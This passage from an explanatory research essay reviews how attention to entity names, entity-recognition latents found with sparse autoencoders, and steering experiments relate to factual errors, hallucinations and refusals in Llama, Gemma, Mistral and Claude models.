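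| Mother tongue | 48% / 46% | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.82 | – | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Citizenship | 63% / 69% | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.58 | – | 0.76 / 0.70 |
| Headquarters | 61% / 66% | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.74 | – | 0.84 / 0.77 |

Attention to the name clearly predicts errors, even though the probe uses no information about the rest of the prompt or the answer. But the model's confidence usually predicts them better. Across the 21 combinations of dataset and model, including those with the 13B model, confidence scores higher in 14, the two tie in one, and the probe scores higher in six, all of which concern mother tongue or citizenship.

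On birth years, the gap between confidence and the attention probe grows with model size. Llama-2 70B answers 66% of these questions correctly, compared with 18% for the 7B model. Confidence also predicts errors better in the larger model, scoring 0.91 rather than 0.82, while the probe scores 0.81 for both. So although larger models attend more to the entity and are more accurate, their attention is no more useful for finding errors.

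Citizenship is the clearest case in favour of attention. At 7B, the probe has an AUROC of 0.71, while confidence has 0.51, which is close to chance. This is odd, because the same model's confidence works well on most other facts. The scoring could be part of the reason. The prompt has the unusual form "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", and a model might continue with "the United States" where the expected answer is "United States". Exact matching would mark this as wrong even though the model was right and confident. A probe could learn that certain names tend to lead to such answers. This is only a guess, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching is strict and can add noise.

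The combined predictor is best or tied for best in most cases, but how much attention adds to confidence depends on the kind of fact. On birth years, the combined predictor has the same AUROC as confidence alone in all three models. On headquarters at 7B, adding attention raises the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84. On citizenship at 70B, the combined predictor does worse than attention alone (0.70 vs. 0.78). Attention and confidence fail in different cases. For example, the model is sometimes confident but wrong while its attention to the name is close to zero. The two signals disagree more in the larger models.

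This probe works about as well with attention weights as with contributions, although the two differed greatly in the work on BERT. When the group replaced each head's weight with the norm of its contribution, the AUROCs on questions with one constraint changed by at most 0.05, and usually by 0.01 or less. One likely reason is that each head has its own coefficient. If the vectors a head reads are unusually short for every name, the coefficient corrects for that, leaving only the differences between names.

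### Questions with two constraints

For a question with two constraints, SAT Probe computes the probability that each is met and multiplies them. If a book has a 0.9 chance of being by the right author and a 0.3 chance of being from the right years, its chance of being correct is 0.27. This assumes the two constraints are independent, which is not quite true. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues could not find a book in Wikidata, they marked both constraints as failed, so the two failures always occur together for an invented title.

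The probe does better against confidence on these questions, scoring higher in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. On books, the probe scores 0.77 with the 7B model and 0.84 with the 70B model, while confidence scores 0.73 and 0.76. Both score lower on Nobel laureates, where the probe reaches 0.66 and confidence 0.65 with the 7B model.

Confidence is a single number for the whole answer, while the probe gives a separate estimate for each constraint. For the 7B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 for whether a book had the right author and 0.71 for whether it had the right date. In principle, a system could therefore report which part of a request the model failed to meet. The published figures don't test that use directly, because they measure how well the probe ranks different prompts on the same constraint, not how well it picks the failed constraint within one prompt. The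 second task can be trivial, since the 7B model got the first letter of a word right 93% of the time and the last letter 23%, so a program that always picked the last letter as the failed constraint would usually be correct.

The laureate questions also make it harder to interpret attention as a sign of stored knowledge. Every prompt contains the phrase "Nobel Prize Winner", while the city changes. Yet attention to that phrase predicted whether the model would name a real laureate, with an AUROC of 0.72 at 7B, 0.77 at 13B and 0.60 at 70B. The model's knowledge of the Nobel Prize is the same for every prompt, so the variation in attention must come from other differences between the prompts. An unfamiliar city may draw attention away from the phrase or leave more for it. The order of the two constraints also varied, and the probe may have picked up the effect of that order.

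### Predicting an error before the model finishes

Attention weights are available after each layer, while confidence is available only after the last, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained probes on the weights up to some intermediate layer. For the 7B and 13B models, probes that used only the first half of the layers performed as well or nearly as well on most datasets. Stopping there would save about half the running time on questions that the model is going to get wrong. Performance dropped slightly more for the 70B model because its later layers added useful information.

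A system that stops early will also abandon some questions the model would have answered correctly. Even when the score used attention from every layer, 27% of the 70B model's answers to the lowest-scoring fifth of birth-year questions were right. The group suggests passing such questions to a larger model, so that a false alarm would only delay the answer.

Geva and colleagues found that attributes move to the final position in the middle to upper layers. If Llama-2 works similarly, a probe that reads only the first half of the network gets much of its information before this transfer is complete. The probe could therefore be picking up how familiar the name is to the model, rather than whether the birth year has reached the final position.

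### What a low score means

SAT Probe can give a low score to an entity that gets a lot of attention, because its coefficients can be negative. Suppose a probe uses two heads, with coefficients of 1.0 and −0.8 and a constant of zero. A name that gets average attention in both heads has a score of $\sigma(0) = 0.50$. Another name gets attention one standard deviation above average in the first head and two above average in the second. Its score is $\sigma(1.0 - 1.6)$, or about 0.35, so the probe gives it a lower chance of a correct answer even though it gets more attention in both heads. The direct evidence that less attention goes with more errors therefore comes from comparing total contributions with accuracy. The AUROCs show only that the pattern of attention over heads contains information about errors.

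That pattern differs between kinds of fact. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one shared probe per model on a mixture of all seven single-constraint datasets and compared it with the separate probes. At 7B, the shared probe's AUROC was at most 0.03 lower. At 70B, it was lower on every dataset, by 0.06 on average, and on songs it was 0.69, compared with 0.79 for the separate probe. The group describes the shared probe as better than popularity overall, but on football teams at 70B it scored 0.71, below popularity's 0.76.

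Part of the loss may come from the mixture, because songs made up only about 7% of it and the three largest datasets made up 86%. Different heads may also matter for different kinds of fact, especially if larger models have more specialised heads. The test used new prompts about the same seven kinds of fact, so it doesn't show how well a shared probe would do on an eighth kind, which a general error detector would have to handle.

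Popularity could explain much of the link between attention and accuracy. Training text contains more about popular players, which could make a model both attend more to their names and answer more questions about them correctly. Attention would then predict errors without containing any information about the particular fact. The probe scored higher than popularity in all 12 comparisons, by margins from 0.01 for football teams at 70B to 0.18 for movies at 70B. But popularity was measured by the number of site links, which only roughly tracks how often a name occurs in the training text, so attention could be a more accurate measure of the same familiarity.

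One way to test this would be to compare players with the same popularity. A stronger test would ask many questions about each player and check whether attention to the name is lower on those the model gets wrong. This would vary only the fact while holding familiarity with the player constant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't design their datasets for this, since they asked for one kind of fact at a time and trained a separate probe for each.

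Name length could also affect the results. The largest attention weight over a name's tokens tends to be higher for longer names because there are more tokens to choose from. If obscure names are longer, this would weaken the observed correlation, but a probe with both positive and negative coefficients could still use length as a clue to obscurity. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), which measures attention to false claims in a prompt, handles a similar problem by including the number of tokens in its regression, and the same adjustment would be easy to make for names.

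The results on mother tongue, between 0.96 and 0.98 in all three models, seem too good for a measure of missing knowledge. They may reflect cues in the names, though this is a conjecture. "Danielle Darrieux" looks French, and a model could answer "French" from the spelling without knowing anything about the actress. If a model tends to be right about people with French-looking names and wrong about some other group, the probe would only need to tell the two groups apart, and heads that respond to spelling might allow that. A test with invented French-sounding names would help. If attention to them looked the same as attention to "Danielle Darrieux", the probe would be responding to the spelling rather than to what the model knows about the person.

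### Tests on later models

The closest retest is by Cheang and colleagues, who trained a probe on attention to entity tokens in Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For errors that depend little on the entity, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 in Llama-3 and 0.87 in Mistral. For errors that depend strongly on the entity, it was only 0.58 in both models. The basic finding therefore extends beyond Llama-2, but mainly for the first kind of error.

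Other recent studies use similar probes but measure something else. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, also trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all heads. The input from each head was how concentrated its attention was, whichever tokens it fell on:

$$D = \log T - H(P)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens that the head can attend to and $H(P)$ is the entropy of its attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. $D$ is zero when all tokens get equal weight and $\log T$ when one token gets all of it. The probe used the average of $D$ over the tokens of the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it had an AUROC of about 0.84 for each of Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B.

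These figures are close to those of SAT Probe, but they don't confirm that attention to the entity is what predicts correctness, because $D$ is high both for a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token and for one that puts it on the name. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads that the probe relied on most, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so other heads must carry much of the same information. If SAT Probe's inputs overlap as much, a large coefficient on one head is weak evidence that this head does anything the others don't. Removing the late layers made almost no difference either, which fits the results on early stopping.

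*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) used the entropy of each head's attention to predict whether answers were correct, in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. Replacing its logistic regression with a small neural network or a set of decision trees changed the AUROC by at most a few points. If this carries over to attention on names, SAT Probe loses little by being linear, and a more complex classifier would probably still predict correctness less well than the model's confidence does.

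The signal is clearer in some models than in others. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found that attention was more spread out during hallucinated answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but found no noticeable change in a Phi model or in Qwen3 32B. This comparison used averages, which could miss a difference that appears in only a few heads or goes in opposite directions in different heads. The successful probe on Qwen3 4B instead learned a coefficient for each head. The effect may also really be weaker in the larger Qwen model.

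Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The 300 questions came from financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation, and each had one correct and one incorrect single-token continuation. Marín appended one or the other and measured the share of attention from that token to the words in the question that determine the correct answer. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, this share averaged 0.60 to 0.65 with the correct token and 0.42 to 0.46 with the incorrect one.

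The direction of the effect agrees with *Attention Satisfies*, but this is weak evidence that attention can predict errors. The model didn't choose the wrong answers, and attention is measured from the answer token, so the query differs between correct and wrong answers. A correct answer may attend more to the decisive words simply because its meaning is closer to theirs. The attention shares are also surprisingly high given how much attention the first token usually receives, so the measure may leave some tokens out.

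The relation can reverse for attention to instructions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had suggested that instructions are also constraints and that their approach might extend to them. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) gave seven models mathematics problems with additional instructions to follow. At each step of the answer, the study found the smallest set of tokens that received half of a head's attention and counted how many belonged to the instructions, adjusting for the instructions' length. At most steps, attention to the instructions was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. The study suggests that this attention interferes with the reasoning, but a model could also attend more to the instructions because it is already struggling. A probe that had learned from factual questions to associate more attention with better answers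 would make the wrong predictions in these cases.

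## Why do models attend less to entities they do not recognise?

The correlation between weak attention and wrong answers doesn't show what weakens the attention. One possible cause is that the early layers add few attributes to an obscure name, so its key matches the extraction heads' queries poorly. Another is that the model computes a separate signal that a name is unfamiliar, which reduces the heads' attention to it. Ferrando and colleagues found such a signal in three open models and showed that manipulating it changes how much the models attend to a name.

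### A signal for familiar names

The group searched for the signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. For a vector $x$ from the residual stream, the autoencoder computes

$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each component $j$ is called a latent. Its activation $a_j(x)$ is the amount of that component in $x$, and its direction $d_j$ is a fixed vector. The JumpReLU function sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active latents, so each vector activates only a few. Researchers can often describe in words what a latent responds to. Ferrando and colleagues used public collections of autoencoders for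 Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and tested each model on three to six attributes of each, with prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right, and they discarded entities with exactly one right answer. This sharpens the contrast, but the results leave out entities about which a model knows a little.

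To choose the latents, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the last token of each name and measured how often every latent in every layer was active. The separation score of a latent for known entities is

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of entities in each group that activate it. The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. Suppose a latent is active on 70% of known players and 10% of unknown ones. Its score for players is 0.60. If it scores 0.50 on films, 0.40 on cities and 0.20 on songs, its lowest score is 0.20. The group selected the latent with the highest such minimum for known entities and did the same for unknown ones, after removing latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The procedure therefore favours a general signal of familiarity over, for example, a latent that recognises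 only famous films.

In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers and level off around layer 9 of 26. The selected known-entity latent is in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent is in layer 15, so both can affect the later heads that extract attributes. A small change in a name can change which latent activates. "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known-entity latent, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown-entity latent.

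Ferrando and colleagues tested names that the models could not have learned, using 283 songs released after the training data ended. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6%, 22% and 13% for the known-entity latent. The unknown-entity latent was active more often, as expected, but it missed almost half of the songs in the Gemma models. Some titles may consist of words that also occur together elsewhere, and the group acknowledges that titles could overlap with the training text.

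The latents might also respond only to how likely the latest token was. The words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another, so such a latent could appear to recognise entities. Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token, using ordinary web text, and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.07. These low correlations are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because the latents are inactive on at least 97% of the tokens in that text, and a strong relation within names would hardly show in the overall correlation. The tokens that activate the unknown-entity latent do tend to have lower probabilities. Comparing only the last tokens of names would test this explanation more directly.

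### From recognition to attention

The group used activation patching to find the heads that carry attributes to the final position. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity, saved the output of one head at the final position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt about an unknown entity. If the prediction moved towards the known entity's attribute, the head's output mattered. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B stood out across players, films, cities and songs: L18H5, which is head 5 in layer 18, and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the output of L18H5 promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", and that of L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both are attribute extraction heads, and both attend more to the last token of the name when the entity is known.

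Ferrando and colleagues then changed the recognition signal directly. They added a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name, an intervention called steering:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

Applying the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name even for known entities, while applying the known-entity direction increased it even for unknown ones.

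The second result helps separate the two possible causes. Adding the known-entity direction to an obscure player's name gives the model no new facts about him, yet the extraction heads attend to his name more. If attention depended only on how many attributes the early layers had found, it would not have increased. So at least part of the attention to a name seems to depend on a general signal of familiarity.

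The likely route is through the name's key. If we leave out normalisation, steering changes the product of query and key to

$$q \cdot k^{\text{new}} = q \cdot k + \alpha\, q \cdot (d_j W_K)$$

Consider a head that reads only the last token of a name and a sink token at the start of the prompt. If both have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.5. Suppose the unknown-entity direction lowers the name's score by 2. Its weight becomes

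$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{0}} \approx 0.12$$

and the sink gets the other 0.88. The head now takes less than a quarter as much from the name as before, although the attributes in the name's vector are still there. The same change has a smaller absolute effect on a head that already reads little from the name: a weight of 0.10 would fall to about 0.015.

Gemma rescales a token's vector to a standard length before computing its key, so adding any long vector shrinks the original content. If the added vector is twice as long as the original and at right angles to it, the original content shrinks to 45% of its former size. Attention could therefore fall whatever the added direction represents. This is why Ferrando and colleagues also steered with random vectors of the same length and with randomly chosen latents from the same layer.

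For the main comparison, they used 100 prompts and averaged the attention to the name over the heads after the steered layer. They set $\alpha$ to 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. The Gemma value is less than half the typical length of the vector, so dilution alone would shrink the original content by only about a tenth. They compared the effect with those of ten random latents, and the table shows how many of these comparisons were statistically significant.

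| Model | Known-entity direction raises attention | Unknown-entity direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Gemma 2 9B is the exception. Its best unknown-entity latent hardly lowered attention more than a random latent did, although the second-best latent did so in 9 of 10 comparisons. The latent that best detects unfamiliar names in this model therefore apparently has little influence on attention. The counts also don't measure how large the changes were, and with 100 prompts even a small average difference can be statistically significant.

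Patching heads L18H5 and L20H3 changes the answer, but familiarity also correlates with attention in many other heads. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know? (2026)* measured how evenly each head in the Bielik models, which have 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, spread its attention on prompts about real and invented entities. The heads that best separated the two groups differed between the four kinds of entity. Only one or two heads were among the best 20 for all four, and the correlation between head rankings for different kinds of entity was 0.27 in the smallest model and 0.56 in the largest. According to the study, these results are compatible with a small causal circuit whose effects spread to later layers. They also mean that a head whose attention differs between familiar and unfamiliar names may play no part in retrieving the fact.

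### What the same directions do to refusals

Chat models often decline to answer questions about people they don't recognise. The Gemma 2 chat models learned this in fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues found the two latents in the base models, then tested whether their directions affected refusals in the chat models.

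They asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind. Steering with the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and the model even declined to give the birthplace of LeBron James. Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but with the known-entity direction it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

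The group also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model instead of adding to it. They altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output had no component along the direction:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is a row vector of length 1 and each row of $W$ is a vector that the matrix can write. The altered model refused much less often. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction, because the intervention doesn't push any activation to an unusually high value. But it removes the direction at every token and in every layer, so it doesn't show where the direction has its effect.

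The experiments by Ferrando and colleagues do not test whether the unknown-entity direction causes refusal by lowering attention to the name, so that the model retrieves nothing and has no answer to give. In the refusal tests, they steered both the last token of the name and the tokens after the question that mark its end, where the direction can influence the reply without going through the name. They also steered much more strongly than in the attention comparison, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the vector.

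One of the paper's examples shows how much the steering strength matters. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered 2B model answered "Berlin, Germany". With $\alpha$ at 100, the strength used in the attention comparison, it still answered "Germany". It first declined to answer at 200. At 500 it described him as a soccer player, and at higher values its answers began to stray from the question. The model already did not recognise Barnhorst, so its attention to his name may have been too low to fall much further. Still, the example gives no reason to think that attention and refusals change together.

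A direct test would add the unknown-entity direction while holding attention to the name fixed. If the model still refused, lower attention could not be the cause of the refusal. The reverse test would lower only the attention weights and count refusals and wrong answers. Without these tests, we can't rule out that the direction affects attention and refusals separately. Steering also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so low attention produced this way cannot mean that the facts about LeBron James are missing.

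### Steering at natural strengths

Strong steering can also produce effects that the signal never has in ordinary use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had selected in Gemma 2 2B and confirmed that they separate known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity direction again had a large effect, raising the refusal rate on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

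They then set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. At a value higher than about 95% of those it takes on real inputs, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. At the far higher value that the published steering reaches, refusals rose by 12 points. The published steering, which also covers the later tokens, had raised refusals by 46 points on another set of questions, so most of its effect probably comes from the later tokens rather than the name.

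Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied latent values between the questions in each pair. In the 148 pairs, the model refused 28 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value into the known-entity question reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Copying the values in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. The intervals for all four effects included zero.

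In another experiment, Che and Li measured accuracy on 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same entity, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name, which should be easier to recognise, raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire vector at the last token of the common name into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known-entity latent changed it by −0.2 points. The information that made the difference was therefore in the name's vector, but the known-entity latent contained very little of it.

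This last result doesn't rule out that recognition controls attention. If the vector for "BFP4F" contains few attributes of the game, a head could attend to it more and still retrieve nothing. The result suggests that recognition is separate from the attributes, and that a stronger recognition signal is not enough for a correct answer.

A single latent may also be too small a part of the signal. Che and Li used a broader direction, the average difference between the vectors of known and unknown entities. In Gemma, removing the difference along this direction at the name eliminated 61% of the gap in refusals, but adding it produced only 27% of the gap. In a Llama 3.1 8B chat model, adding it produced 89% of the gap and removing it eliminated only 7%. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate when one copy is removed. In a separate experiment, removing a direction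 for refusing instructions at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it in all layers and at all tokens lowered them by 45. The small effects at the name may therefore understate how much the model relies on recognition.

Che and Li's main tests measure refusals and accuracy, so they do not show whether recognition affects attention at natural strengths. Ferrando and colleagues used weaker steering in their attention comparison than in their refusal tests, but an $\alpha$ of 100 could still exceed the values the latents normally reach. Setting the latents to values observed on real names and measuring the attention in L18H5 and L20H3 would answer the question.

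### Known entities and the default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. They replaced its MLPs with a network of 30 million features, which play a similar role to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and traced how the features active on one prompt excite or inhibit one another. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps that lead to a particular output token.

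Claude does not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When it was continuing a text about which sport he plays, it wrote "Pickleball". When it was asked as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features led to the refusal. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so the model seems ready to refuse by default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect.

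When the model was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-entity and known-answer features for Batkin, and the model then named a sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

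The graph can show what information the heads moved from "Jordan" and what effect it had, but not why they attended to "Jordan". This is because the replacement network replaces only the MLPs. For attention, Lindsey and colleagues copied the weights that Claude had computed on the prompt and held them fixed while building the graph. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic later studied why heads attend where they do in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions* (2025).

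These graphs hold attention fixed, so they describe a way for recognition to affect refusals without changing attention. Known-entity features can inhibit the "can't answer" features through whatever attention the heads already give the name. This makes it more plausible that the two effects Ferrando and colleagues found are separate consequences of the same signal. Claude and Gemma may differ, however, and the evidence for the circuit in Claude is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues chose successful cases and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

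The circuit can also fail to stop a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. So recognising Karpathy suppressed the refusal even though the model did not reliably know the title of a paper he wrote. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate direction that partly predicts such errors.

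Refusal features can reflect the role a model is playing as well as what it knows. In other work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers found that an "I don't know" feature became more active when the model played the part of a child, even though it knew the answer.

### How training could produce the pattern

If attention depends on familiarity, training must have created that dependence. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, give a mathematical account for a much simplified model, with one layer and one attention head. It predicts an attribute from the tokens of a sentence such as "[Name]'s major was". Each token $s$ has an attention strength $z_s$, and $y_{o,s}$ measures how strongly the token supports the answer $o$. The score of an answer is the sum over all the tokens:

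$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s z_s\, y_{o,s}$$

Attention and content multiply each other, so each affects how fast the other changes. A token that the head already attends to gets larger updates to its content, and a token with useful content gets larger updates to its attention. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the following quantity stays constant during training:

$$z_s^2 - c \sum_o y_{o,s}^2$$

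where $c$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rates. If the model learns strong associations for a token, the second term grows, and the attention must grow with it. For example, let $c$ be 1 and the constant be 0.01. A token about which the model has learned nothing has an attention strength of 0.1. If the squared associations of another token add up to 4, its strength is about 2.

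This gives a reason why a model might attend little to names it has rarely seen. Their tokens have had few chances to acquire associations, so training has done little to increase the attention they get. This explanation goes beyond the main result of Wang and colleagues, who show that tokens associated with a few specific answers should get more attention than tokens such as "the", which occur with almost any answer. In tests on one-layer models, the correlation between a token's attention and the diversity of its answers was below −0.8.

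Wang and colleagues also trained two small multi-layer models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies of invented people. With one biography per person, Pythia got the first token of an attribute right 96% of the time on the training texts but only 15% when the same facts appeared in new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, it was right 95% of the time on both. Qwen showed the same pattern. They explain this through attention. When the same phrase occurs in many people's biographies, it goes with many different answers and predicts none of them well, so the model learns to rely on the name instead.

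The experiment helps to explain why models attend to names at all, but it does not compare famous and obscure people. The theory also treats each token separately. It can't explain why Gemma responds differently to "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine", since "turquoise" must have appeared many times in Gemma's training data. To recognise the title, a model has to detect that the words belong together.

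*localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces how GPT-2 Small may perform this check. It started from five familiar pairs of words, including "George Bush" and "hot dog", and five unfamiliar ones, such as "Shark car". One neuron in the first layer was active on all the familiar pairs and almost inactive on the unfamiliar ones. Its main input came from an attention head in the same layer. At the second word of a familiar pair, this head attended almost entirely to the first word, but in an unfamiliar pair it spread its attention over about five tokens. Attention to words that often begin a pair raises the neuron's activation and attention to filler words lowers it, so the neuron activates only when the head's attention is concentrated on the first word.

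If larger models work in a similar way, early attention heads determine whether the parts of a name belong together, and the resulting signal later influences how much the extraction heads attend to the whole name. The post covers only the first step, and it is more about familiar phrases, such as "hot dog" and "real estate", than knowledge about entities.

It also suggests that a recognition signal might help the model ignore false matches. A model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations overlap, and an unfamiliar pair of words can partly activate the attributes of a familiar one. The same reasoning could apply to extraction heads, which might otherwise pass on some of Michael Jordan's attributes when a prompt mentions "Michael Joordan". No experiment has tested this explanation. The circuit is also an imperfect check. As a filter for pairs that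 GPT-2 Small recognises, it selected "Tom Brady" and "Chicago Tribune", but also "Pope Anna" and "electrical flowers".

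## Can a model attend strongly to an entity and still be wrong?

An attention weight sets how much a head reads from a name, but the name's vector may hold several attributes, some of which may be wrong for the question. Cheang and colleagues argue that a model that gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace can recall it the same way it would recall "Honolulu". The early layers could load both cities into the vector at the last token of his name, and the attention heads might pass on the wrong one.

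In such a case, more attention makes the error worse. Consider a single head and ignore the later layers. Its contribution to the lead of "Chicago" over "Honolulu" is

$$\Delta = A\, f(x)\cdot(u_{\text{Chicago}} - u_{\text{Honolulu}})$$

where $A$ is the weight on the last token of the name, $f(x)$ is the transformed content of that token, and the two $u$ vectors are the model's output weights for the two cities. Suppose the content favours Chicago, and everything after $A$ multiplies out to 2. With a weight of 0.2, Chicago's lead is 0.4, which makes it about 1.5 times as likely as Honolulu if nothing else favours either city. With a weight of 0.6, the lead is 1.2 and Chicago is 3.3 times as likely. Because the weight is never negative, it can't reverse the lead. That would take different content at the name, or another head that reads something else from it.

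### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people to find out how common such errors are. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, as in "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". The Obama example is therefore not from their data. They left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from the name alone. A program compared the name or date in each answer with the one in Wikidata, and then another language model judged the answers that didn't match.

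The researchers then divided the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name. They blocked attention from the final position to the entity tokens and compared the model's output distribution before ($P$) and after ($Q$), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

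With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8, and blocking reduces it to 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking the name of an obscure person only lowers "Portland" from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is about 0.002.

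The threshold was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, meaning errors that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the entity, and those below it counted as unassociated hallucinations. Llama-3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral 7B, the numbers were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

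These counts allow a rough estimate of how reliable an answer is when it depends on the name more strongly than the average correct answer does. If half of Llama's correct answers are above that average, then about 1,750 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones depend strongly on the name. The model would be right in about 55% of these cases, compared with about 19% of the rest. The real split of the correct answers could be different, but on this estimate, answers that depend strongly on the name are much more likely to be correct, and nearly half of them are still wrong.

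The kind of error varies with how famous the person is. Among people with the fewest Wikipedia readers, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among the most-read people, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were associated hallucinations, which made up roughly three in ten of the model's mistakes in that group. A strong but misleading link requires the model to have learned something about a person, which is much more likely if the person is famous.

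### The route from the name to the answer

Cheang and colleagues disrupted three parts of the computation to see which mattered for each kind of answer. For correct answers, the output changed most when they corrupted the name's vectors in the early layers, blocked attention from the final position to the name in the middle layers, or corrupted the vector at the final position in the later layers. This agrees with the three-step account of Geva and colleagues. The same disruptions had large effects on associated hallucinations and smaller effects on unassociated ones.

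They also measured the attention contribution from the name in the undisrupted model. In each layer, they added the contributions from all the name's tokens through all the heads and took the norm of the sum. In the middle layers of Llama-3 8B, this norm was about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but consistently lower for unassociated hallucinations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had treated strong attention to the name as a sign of a correct answer, and this result contradicts them for associated hallucinations.

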